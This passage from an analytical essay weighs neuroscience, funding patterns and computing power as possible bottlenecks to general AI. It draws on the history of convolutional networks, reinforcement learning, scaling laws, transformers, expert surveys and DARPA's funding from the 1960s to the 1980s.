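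The weight sharing that made convolutional networks practical contradicted the biology of Hubel and Wiesel's cats. Gershman went back to the 1959 paper and found that the cells differed in shape, that their areas of response varied from 4 to 10 degrees across, and that some cells responded to one eye and some to both. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel added that these areas grow larger away from the centre of vision. Fukushima and his successors kept the idea of small local detectors in layers and dropped the rest.

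An engineer could have arrived at the shared weights by thinking about pictures, since a cat in the left half of a photograph is still a cat in the right half. Sliding one small filter across a signal was also a standard technique in signal processing. Layers of local detectors may have been harder to think of without Hubel and Wiesel's work, so studying the brain probably did save time there.

AI researchers could have more to take from the visual system. Gershman notes that models built on Hubel and Wiesel's description account for surprisingly little of the activity in visual cortex. UA.News' *Researchers find a discrepancy between AI and brain mechanisms* (2026) describes another gap, which Kohitij Kar's team found recently. Researchers usually test how well a vision model's internal signals predict the responses of neurons. Kar's team also tested the reverse, using 1,320 images of ten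 familiar objects and another 300 in styles such as drawings and outlines. The models predicted the neurons' responses well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' internal signals much less well. The team found no such imbalance when it compared one brain with another. The models therefore seem to solve part of the task in ways the primate brain may not use.

The most useful finding for the neuroscience side is that the parts of a model that matched the brain better also predicted people's behaviour better. This doesn't show that those parts made the model more capable. Predicting people's behaviour includes predicting their mistakes, and a developer who wants a machine to see well has no particular reason to care whether it makes the same ones.

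### Animal learning and reinforcement learning

Zador and colleagues say that insights into animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. The behaviour was mostly conditioning, as when a dog that often hears a bell before meals begins to salivate at the bell. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, computer scientists who read widely in psychology, wanted to explain such learning and build machines that could do it.

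The method at the centre of their work is temporal-difference learning. A program keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect from each situation, and corrects it as soon as a better estimate becomes available:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here *α* sets the size of the correction and *γ* discounts future rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% after the next pair of moves. With *α* at 0.1, no discount and no reward until the end of the game, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. The program can thus learn from changes in its own estimates before the game ends.

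To test whether experiments inspired temporal-difference learning, Gershman compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 and 1990 publications on conditioning. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the second uses the method. He argues that if the experiments had suggested it, we might have expected Sutton and Barto to find it by 1981. Between the two publications, it was their understanding of the mathematical problem that changed. The biological evidence came afterwards, in the 1990s, when neuroscientists found that dopamine-releasing cells respond much as the method's error signal does.

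Psychologists raised the question by watching what animals do, which required no knowledge of their brains. The question was valuable, even though mathematics supplied the answer. Engineers had also come close to the answer by another route. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that learned to play draughts partly by moving its evaluation of one position towards its evaluation of a later one, and he drew no connection with animals.

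### Replayed memories

When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire at particular places along the way. Later, while the rat rests or sleeps, many of the same cells fire again in a similar order but faster, as if the animal were going over the route. Neuroscientists call this replay, and many suspect that it helps the brain turn recent experience into lasting memory.

Experience replay is a simple AI technique in which a program trains on stored records of its past experience. A program learning a video game records what was on the screen at each moment, what it did, what it scored and what came next. During training, it draws records at random instead of learning only from the latest ones. Otherwise, a network that had spent ten minutes on one level would adjust all its weights to that level and get worse at the others. Random draws mix old and new situations, and they let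 the program learn from the same record many times. DeepMind used experience replay in its 2015 program that learned to play dozens of Atari games, and described the technique as biologically inspired.

Experience replay probably did not come directly from neuroscience. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992, two years before the neuroscientists Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats. Earlier experiments had hinted at replay in the brain, but Lin reused experience for the practical reason that trial and error is slow. The engineered version also lacks most of what makes the biological one interesting. It stores exact copies of experiences and, in its basic form, draws single moments at random, whereas a rat's hippocampus tends to replay sequences.

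AI researchers take an interest in the biology. According to the Picower Institute, a neuroscience centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the 25 papers from its laboratories that are cited most often in AI papers include several on Wilson's work, which examines how the hippocampus and other regions encode and replay movement through a maze. Wilson himself says that many of the big ideas in AI came from biology. Replay may be better described as an example of what Gershman calls convergence: engineers propose a method, neuroscientists find something like it in the brain, and both become more confident that it is a good one. The brain would then be useful for checking ideas as well as for suggesting them.

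### What citations show about the traffic between the fields

Four famous cases are a small sample, chosen for their fame. Citations offer a broader view. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that AI papers were relying less and less on psychology and cognitive science, while industrial laboratories played a growing role.

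*Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra, reports a citation analysis of the two fields. Duarte found that the link between them is growing but narrow. Most of what neuroscience gets from AI is tools, such as methods for analysing data, and much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. He writes that surprisingly little of the machinery behind AI's recent achievements came from neuroscience, though he still regards the brain as the only known intelligence that is fully general.

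The finding about classical concepts counts against the view that missing neuroscience is the bottleneck. If AI researchers mainly use old ideas about the brain, that suggests they were not waiting for new ones. Zador and colleagues concede much of this. They say the findings that guided AI are often decades old, and they include those behind attention, a mechanism in today's language models that they trace loosely to the brain. They think neuroscientists have since learned an enormous amount that AI has not used, and they blame a shortage of people trained in both fields. Their complaint is as much about incentives as about missing knowledge, because funders pay for training in neuroscience mainly to improve health and to understand the brain for its own sake. They suggest this may explain why decades passed between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and its use in modern machine learning.

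A defender of the strong claim can reply that AI researchers use old ideas because neuroscience has not yet produced the new ones they need, including an account of how brains store memories. Citations cannot test this reply because they only record the use of discoveries that have already been made.

Citations may also miss real influence. Few people who train neural networks cite McCulloch and Pitts, and people who use convolutional networks are more likely to cite LeCun than a study of cat vision. One of two commentaries on Duarte's analysis in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section argues for tracing the history through the people who carried ideas between the fields. In the other, Kim Stachenfeld, who works in both neuroscience and AI, argues that the rising absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers represents substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel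 properties that brains are thought to have.

Invented figures can illustrate her point about absolute numbers. If AI grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000 while the brain-inspired share fell from 5% to 2%, the number of brain-inspired papers would still rise from 500 to 2,000. The share measures how much the field depends on neuroscience, while the count measures how much brain-inspired work is going on. Neither is quite enough to show what holds AGI back, because one paper could matter more than the other 1,999. The parallels are also ambiguous, since a design can resemble the brain because somebody copied the brain or because engineers and evolution arrived at the same solution to the same problem.

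David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist and another signatory of the white paper, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. The outlook in his interview with The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), is that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still provide insights for AI in the long term. This is much more modest than Hawkins's claim. It also allows that better AI may have to come first, and that neuroscientists will then use it to work out how the brain works.

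## The case that neither is the bottleneck

Sussillo's view that AI will help neuroscience first makes sense only if AI can keep improving without new discoveries about the brain. Some researchers think it has been doing so for decades, and they also doubt that impatient funders were the main obstacle. They think progress has depended on computing power and on general methods that can use it, and that neither patient funders nor a theory of the brain could have brought AGI much closer until computers were fast enough.

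### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, made the argument in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use a lot of computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. The available computers hardly change during a single research project, so researchers improve results mainly by adding what they know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, computers become far more powerful, and a simple method that can use the extra power overtakes one that relies on that knowledge.

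His first example is chess, where the program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game, and they objected that people do not play chess that way. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, some researchers in the 1970s programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more computation outperformed their systems.

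This view leaves little room for blaming funders. In an invented example, the cost of a calculation halves every two years, so it falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, in 40 years. A training run that cost $5 million in 2020 would then have cost about $5 trillion in 1980, more than the whole American economy produced that year. Even a patient funder could not have paid for it. The example assumes that AGI needs this much computation. Someone who knew a more efficient method might have managed with far less, and Hawkins hopes to find one in the neocortex, Voss in cognitive architectures.

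Sutton chose his own examples, and they come from fields with clear measures of success. They also count against only one way of learning from minds. He writes that "building in how we think we think", such as simple ideas about space or objects, fails in the long run. He wants researchers to build in only methods that can discover such ideas. Neuroscientists might supply a method of that kind if they found out how the brain adjusts its connections when it learns. Even in computer vision, he writes, modern networks kept the notion of convolution, which owes something to Hubel and Wiesel's research on cats.

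### How error falls as computing power grows

Sutton argues that more computation wins eventually, but he doesn't say how much improvement a given amount will bring. Scaling laws do. A scaling law is a formula, based on measurements of many trained models, for how a model's error falls as its computing power, data or number of parameters grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known ones for language models in 2020. They usually take this form:

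error = *k* × *C*⁻ᵃ

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *k* sets the starting level, and *a* determines how fast the error falls. For a language model, the error is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the word that came next. An error of 4 is equivalent to guessing among about 55 equally likely words. The example below starts at an error of 4 and sets *a* at 0.05, close to the value Kaplan's team found.

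| Illustration: computing power | Error | Equivalent number of equally likely words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 55 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 35 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 7 |

Every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11%, so halving the error takes about a million times as much. The returns diminish steeply but predictably. Developers can train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate how well a large one will do before paying to train it. A measured relation between resources and performance is one of Levin and Maas's signs that a problem is ready for large investment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in computing power used for training at 4.5 times a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase would take only about nine years.

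A scaling law predicts a model's average error on text, but not what the model will be able to do. A developer could know next year's error to two decimal places without knowing whether the model could run a company. The growth in computing power also may not last. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that scaling models and data was the main driver of the last decade's progress, but that it is unclear how long the economy, chip production and energy supplies can sustain exponential growth.

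Better algorithms matter too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists them with computing power and data as the key drivers of progress, and cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that algorithmic improvements double the effective computing budget roughly every nine months. At that rate, a laboratory with a flat computing budget could, after three years, do what had once taken 16 times as much computing power. Ideas evidently contributed a good deal, so it is hard to argue that computing power was the only limit. This would support the neuroscience explanation only if the ideas had come from studying the brain, and the most important recent one, the transformer, mostly did not.

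### What a transformer does

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It also marks each token's position in the text, because otherwise it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

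The next step, attention, combines information from different tokens. For each token, the network calculates how relevant each of the others is, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' numbers in those proportions. In a sentence that begins "When Anna lent her brother a bike, he", the network might give "brother" a share of 0.6 when it updates "he", and divide the remaining 0.4 among the other words. The numbers for "he" would then carry information mostly about the brother. A smaller network then processes each token's numbers separately, and the transformer repeats both steps through many layers. Finally, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

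Before 2017, recurrent networks seemed the best way to handle language. They contain loops, as the brain does, and read a text one word at a time while carrying forward a summary of what came before. But the error signal used to train them tends to fade or grow out of control as it passes back through a long sequence. Training is also slow, because a recurrent network needs a thousand successive steps to read a thousand words. A transformer can process all thousand words at once during training. This suits graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel, so developers could train much larger models on much more text.

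### How little it resembles a brain

The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes how far the transformer departs from biology. A transformer has no loops and no internal activity that unfolds over time, so it cannot track elapsed time. ChatGPT, for example, cannot properly wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program. The brain holds recent information partly in the ongoing activity of its circuits, whereas a transformer's only working memory is the growing text, which it reprocesses at every step.

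Attention in neural networks is less closely linked to the brain than its name suggests. Zador and colleagues traced the mechanism loosely to the brain, but according to The Transmitter, cognitive neuroscientists use the term for something different, the way expectations and deliberate control change what the brain processes. Neurons are also not well suited to the arithmetic, because attention multiplies one set of signals by another, while most steps in a neural network multiply signals by the strengths of connections.

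Anthony Zador, the first author of the NeuroAI white paper, has conceded much of this. In the interview *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he called transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI", because they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. He attributes their success basically to how well they match current GPUs.

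Zador also said he had been wrong about language models. Until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he believed that none would be any good without grounding, meaning some connection between its words and the physical world. Afterwards he looked for questions that would expose the lack of grounding, such as what is wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. GPT-3.5 failed that question, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length. He concluded that language is in some sense a closed system, so a model can learn to answer almost any question reasonably from words alone.

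Zador had good reason to expect grounding to matter, since every animal brain develops inside a body. His mistake shows how unsafe it is to infer what a machine must have from what the brain has. He still thinks neuroscience can help AI learn from less data and use less energy.

Developers also built these very capable models without understanding how they work, which is a problem for Hawkins's argument. As The Transmitter points out, people have access to every connection and weight in ChatGPT, but this has not brought any immediate or deep understanding of it.

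The brain may not even be the best design to copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a human brain would need about 10,000 times more data than it gets in a lifetime to make the best use of its capacity, if the best balance between computing power and training data is the same for brains as for AI systems. That is a big assumption. But if it holds, an engineer with plenty of data and computing power should not expect the brain's design to be the best available, since evolution lacked those resources and had to produce an animal that could cope within a few years of birth.

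Transformers still store what they learn in the strengths of connections, an old idea from neuroscience, but almost everything engineers added later is unlike the brain.

### What experts expected in 2013

Many experts had expected studies of the mind and brain to contribute more. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI authors. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and 170 of the 549 people invited replied.

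"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" reports a 2012–13 survey of which research approaches experts thought might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose more than one. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%, followed by algorithms from computational neuroscience and integrated cognitive architectures, with 42.0% each. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. The last three have since contributed most, as developers have built the most general AI systems by training neural networks on large datasets with faster hardware.

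The poll reflects less badly on brain science than this suggests. Computational neuroscience and neural networks were only about four respondents apart, and many people presumably chose both. Almost a third, 32.5%, chose methods that were still completely unknown, which was a fair description of the transformer at the time. And if today's systems cannot yet do most human professions, cognitive science may still prove essential to building systems that can.

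The survey is fairly good evidence, though, that if AI researchers neglected brain science, it was not because they thought it useless. According to the results page on the conference site PT-AI, 107 respondents came from computer science and only three from biology, physiology or neuroscience, so the enthusiasm for neuroscience came overwhelmingly from people outside the field. They underestimated how far they could get with the methods and equipment they already had.

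An earlier vote suggests that few people expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's architecture soon. Müller and Bostrom also obtained unpublished results from a 2006 Dartmouth conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Asked when anyone would understand that architecture well enough to simulate human thought, 59 of 110 voters chose more than 50 years or never.

### What researchers say limits progress

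Surveys that ask directly about inputs give a less clear-cut picture than Sutton does. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, which received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, while only 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power and 51% of unique data. If their budgets doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth would buy computing power.

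The same researchers gave computing power more credit when asked about the whole field. The table compares their answers with those from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which received 738 responses from authors at two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with about half as much of each input.

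| Input | Strongly agree that it drove the past decade's progress (Gelles and colleagues) | Strongly agree that it will drive the next decade's (Gelles and colleagues) | Median progress lost with less of it (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 59% | 40% | 60% |
| Data | 47% | 44% | 50% |
| Algorithms | 31% | 53% | 50% |
| Funding or other support | 33% | 42% | 35% |
| Researchers or their effort | 32% | 35% | 25% |

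Computing power leads in both accounts of the past, but part of its lead in the AI Impacts survey may come from the wording. Respondents had to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, so the same budget would have bought only a quarter as much. They had to imagine a smaller reduction in funding, by half. The inputs also overlap, because laboratories use funding to buy computing power and hire researchers. Some of computing power's 60% could therefore fairly be attributed to funding.

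A larger survey in 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), repeated the question. It had 2,778 respondents, though each question went to only some of them. Cheaper computing again ranked as the most important input, but opinions varied widely, and the inputs were rated similarly enough that Grace and colleagues thought the results were evidence against the common view that computing power is the dominant driver. Suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question.

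These surveys include some people who are trying to build general systems and many more who are not. Two-thirds of respondents to the survey by Gelles and colleagues worked in universities, and a specialist in small medical datasets may not need many more GPUs. The heaviest users of computing power worried most about getting enough of it. Gelles and colleagues say that a lack of computing power was holding back progress towards more general models, although this affected only a small minority of AI researchers. That minority's experience is the most relevant to a question about AGI.

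None of the surveys listed brain science as an input. Respondents who thought neuroscience was the bottleneck could express that only by choosing algorithms, which may partly explain why 53% expected algorithms to drive progress over the next decade. The surveys therefore cannot rule out the neuroscience explanation. But they are evidence that money was not the main constraint, since respondents thought halving funding would have reduced progress by only about a third.

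### The evidence of 2026

AI has since advanced much faster than the people in these surveys expected. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance by about 2050. About three years after the survey, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. This may not strictly meet the survey's milestone, which required the AI to solve the problem without further human input, but researchers who expected to wait until 2050 are unlikely to have foreseen anything like it.

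This is the best evidence that AI can advance without new neuroscience. Claude is a large language model, and its developers built it without an agreed theory of how the brain reasons. Nobody can now say that language models will stall well short of original mathematics, as a supporter of Hawkins could have in 2019.

Forecasts have also moved. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

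Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI systems are already doing part of the research work that people used to do alone.

The group's forecasts have swung a good deal. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, at the end of December 2025 the group moved its expected date for superintelligence back to 2034. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, brought forward his estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shortened the forecasts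 only slightly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does not fully accept the latest change. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he agrees with the move towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The basis of the forecasts matters more to the dispute about bottlenecks than the dates do. By August the group was estimating how much effective computing power automated coding would require, based on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and how much money it earns. None of these measures depends on a discovery about the brain. The forecasters could be wrong to leave such discoveries out, but their methods make the disagreement unusually easy to test. If progress stalls while computing power keeps growing, the case that missing neuroscience is the bottleneck will be much stronger.

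Researchers who expect AI to automate its own development see other limits ahead. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 study, reports 16 interviews in which people discussed what might hold this back. Computing power came up in 11 of them and data in five. Some interviewees thought engineers could overcome the limits on computing power, while others expected physical barriers. One said that human time, now a key constraint, would stop being one once the models were good enough.

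### Whether proofs amount to general intelligence

A defender of the neuroscience view can accept all of this and still deny that mathematics is a good test of generality. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can give a model millions of problems and reward it for each correct answer. Few human jobs provide feedback like this. A manager who reorganises a department may wait two years to find out whether it helped, and even then people will disagree.

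GPT-5's failure to store long-term memories and LeCun's complaint about driving both fit this objection. Zador's idea that language is a closed system supports it too, because mathematics is more closed than most things people do. More computing power might fill these gaps, or continual learning might require a method that the brain uses but nobody has found yet.

The other side replies that an AI able to do AI research could look for the missing method itself, perhaps by studying the brain. Neuroscience would then have contributed to AGI, but human ignorance of the brain would not have been the bottleneck, because building better AI first was the quickest way to overcome that ignorance. This argument depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics. Testing a new training method gives a clear result within days or weeks, but the judgement needed to choose which method to test is much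 harder to grade.

Sutton's own view is another difficulty for anyone who uses his essay to defend language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he doubted that they were the route to real intelligence, because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. In the essay, he had called for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on most of the internet contains an enormous amount of what people have discovered.

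Language models only partly fit the bitter lesson. They are general learners that improve with more computation, but they learn mainly from human knowledge, and Sutton expects methods that depend on human knowledge to level off. Developers have partly answered him by training models on problems with checkable answers, where a model can find solutions that no person wrote down. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that such systems can help produce new knowledge. If Sutton is still right, something important is missing, but he would look for it in learning from experience rather than in the anatomy of the brain.

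## Whether short-term funding delayed general AI before 2020

If the incentive argument is right, AI should have moved towards generality when funders were patient and away from it when they wanted quick results. American military funding offers a test, because its terms changed sharply between the 1960s and the 1980s.

### A decade of money with few conditions

In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) opened an office for computing research, which later provided most of the country's support for AI. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, ARPA's Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For the first 10 to 15 years of ARPA funding, McCarthy, Minsky and their colleagues faced essentially no demand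 for applications.

The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA funded well-connected groups without holding a formal competition or asking them to promise particular results. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, as saying that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

This is close to what critics of short-term funding ask for, and it did not produce a general system. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. By the early 1970s, the best-known work at MIT was on "microworlds", simulated settings with very few objects. Terry Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU answered typed questions about coloured blocks on a table. Researchers hoped to extend its techniques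 to language in general, but could not. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that Winograd later called the program's famous dialogue carefully scripted and said the program was never reliable even in its own small world.

These researchers chose microworlds because a program that searched through possible plans soon ran out of time and memory in anything larger. No sponsor had forced them to. For example, a program with 5 possible actions at each step has about 10 million ten-step plans to consider, while one with 50 has about 100 million billion. A bigger computer budget could not have made up for an increase that large.

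A defender of the incentive argument can reply that ARPA gave long-term funding to the wrong people. Most of its AI money went to a few laboratories whose founders all favoured symbolic AI, which works by applying explicit rules to symbols. The 1960s therefore show that long-term funding was not enough by itself, but they don't show what it would have done for other methods.

### The turn to applied work

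Funders became more demanding from 1969. That year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. (Haigh gives 1973 as the date of the law that tied ARPA to military needs.) The same year, Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which brought demands for interim reports and tangible results.

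In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, wrote a sceptical survey of the field for Britain's science research council. The survey prompted the US Defense Department to set up its own panel, and DARPA then moved money from robotics to work with a military purpose. SRI, where Nilsson worked, had committed heavily to robotics, so the shift hurt it. This helps explain why Nilsson's sponsors kept asking what exactly his robot would do.

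Lighthill's report is some of the best evidence for the incentive argument because he objected specifically to the general aim. He supported industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but opposed the ambitious work meant to unite them in a new science of machine intelligence. His influence is easy to exaggerate, though. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh, and that it is unclear whether the report caused cuts elsewhere.

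The field as a whole kept growing. The National Academies found that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much. Membership of the AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. But membership figures don't show what the members worked on, and the new conditions could have narrowed research even as the field grew.

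Yet expert systems, the most important narrow programs of the period, began before the conditions changed. An expert system applies rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists in one subject. Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford started the first, DENDRAL, in 1965, four years before the Mansfield Amendment, to work out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that Feigenbaum concluded from DENDRAL that a program's success depended on how much expert knowledge it contained and how good that knowledge was. If he was right, researchers had a scientific reason to build narrow programs, since nobody could write down expert knowledge of every subject.

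Money then made the narrow route far more attractive. The computer manufacturer DEC estimated that XCON, an expert system that worked out which parts each order needed, was saving it $40 million a year. Companies hired promising students out of graduate school for $30,000 a year. Some of those students might otherwise have spent the 1980s on harder problems, and this loss would not appear in any research budget.

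The federal budgets do show a turn towards applied work. The figures below, from the National Academies, are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The Strategic Computing Program was a large DARPA programme that began in 1983.

| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| Applied research, without Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 54.5 | 73.0 |
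| Applied share, without Strategic Computing | 22% | 40% | 46% |
| Applied research, with Strategic Computing | 61.5 | 170.5 | 188.0 |
| Applied share, with Strategic Computing | 58% | 68% | 69% |

Excluding Strategic Computing, total funding rose from $57 million in 1984 to $159 million in 1988, and the applied share more than doubled. Applied work received most of the new money, but spending on basic research also nearly doubled, so a researcher with a long-term idea had more federal money to apply for than four years earlier. Basic research is a much wider category than research on general intelligence, however. The budgets don't show how much of the $86 million for basic research went to anything that might have led to AGI.

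### What AI researchers were writing about

In *That's AI?*, Sweeney (2003) tried to measure the field's aims from its literature instead of its budgets. She started with the 1,374 scientific works listed in the bibliography of a leading AI textbook from 1995, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. She set aside 378 that were not AI research or that she could not find, and classified the other 996 by the kind of machine they described.

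Sweeney found that 987 of the works, or 99%, described machines meant to think or act ideally, by finding the correct or best answer. Only 27 described machines that imitated human thought or behaviour, and some works described both kinds. She thought this mattered because most people expect AI to produce machines that behave like humans, and because machines built for ideal performance do not easily extend to many tasks.

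The count supports the incentive argument less than it appears to, because a machine can be general without being human-like. Sweeney put Cyc, one of the most ambitious general projects ever attempted, among the works on ideal thinking, and she gave IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, as an example of ideal behaviour. Her figures do show that very few researchers were trying to copy human thought, so they may better support the view that AI neglected the study of minds. The figures also come from a single book's bibliography, and its authors chose what to include according to their own interests.

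### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

The Strategic Computing Program had a great deal of money but lacked the knowledge needed to reach its goal of a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years, partly because Congress feared that Japan's Fifth Generation project would take the lead in computing. Roland and Shiman put the final cost at $1,000,417,775.68.

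Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid, with chips and other infrastructure at the bottom, then new computer designs, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would pay only for products, so he committed the programme to building a driverless vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles.

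The most general part of DARPA's plan was what Roland and Shiman call a "generic expert system", a program that could reason about any subject once somebody had loaded the relevant knowledge. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's target was 30,000 rules, with 12,000 applied every second. The computing office's yearly support for AI was to rise from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer saw a risk that there would be too few scientists to use the money.

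IntelliCorp, a young company, won one of the contracts and agreed to write a single program that could plan, track several hypothetical situations at once, take short cuts where they made sense and explain how it had reached its conclusions. Researchers had worked on all of these abilities before but had never combined them, and the programme never produced a generic system that did. Computer vision was the other great disappointment. DARPA abandoned the driverless vehicle at the end of 1987 and did not announce until January 2026 that a later programme for off-road driving was approaching its conclusion (DARPA, 2026).

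Strategic Computing had successes, but they were narrow. Its work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded the original targets, and people have said that software for planning military transport, which the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War, was worth everything the programme spent on AI. Roland and Shiman conclude that a central plan can connect parts that already exist, as engineers did for the Apollo spacecraft, but the parts of machine intelligence still had to be invented. In Levin and Maas's terms, the surface area was too small for the budget.

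Strategic Computing is strong evidence that a shortage of money was not what held back general AI in the 1980s. It is weaker evidence about whether impatience did, because the programme was run impatiently in several ways. Roland and Shiman head one part of their chapter on the driverless vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration", which could also describe the Narrow AI Trap. Managers tried at least eight ways of running the programme, and budget cuts disrupted it in 1986 and 1987. Researchers might have learned more from the same money in a calmer programme, though Roland and Shiman find it hard to see how Strategic Computing could have reached its goal.

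DARPA's later funding also gives some reason to doubt that sponsors wanted only narrow systems. In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) write that the agency paid for systems that combined many abilities in the 1960s, and tried again in the 1980s and 2000s. In their experience, researchers tend to stay within their own specialities, and the push to combine these usually has to come from a sponsor. They helped to run such programmes at DARPA, so they have a reason to give the agency credit. But if they are right, the sponsor sometimes wanted generality more than the researchers did.

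### Cyc and OpenCog

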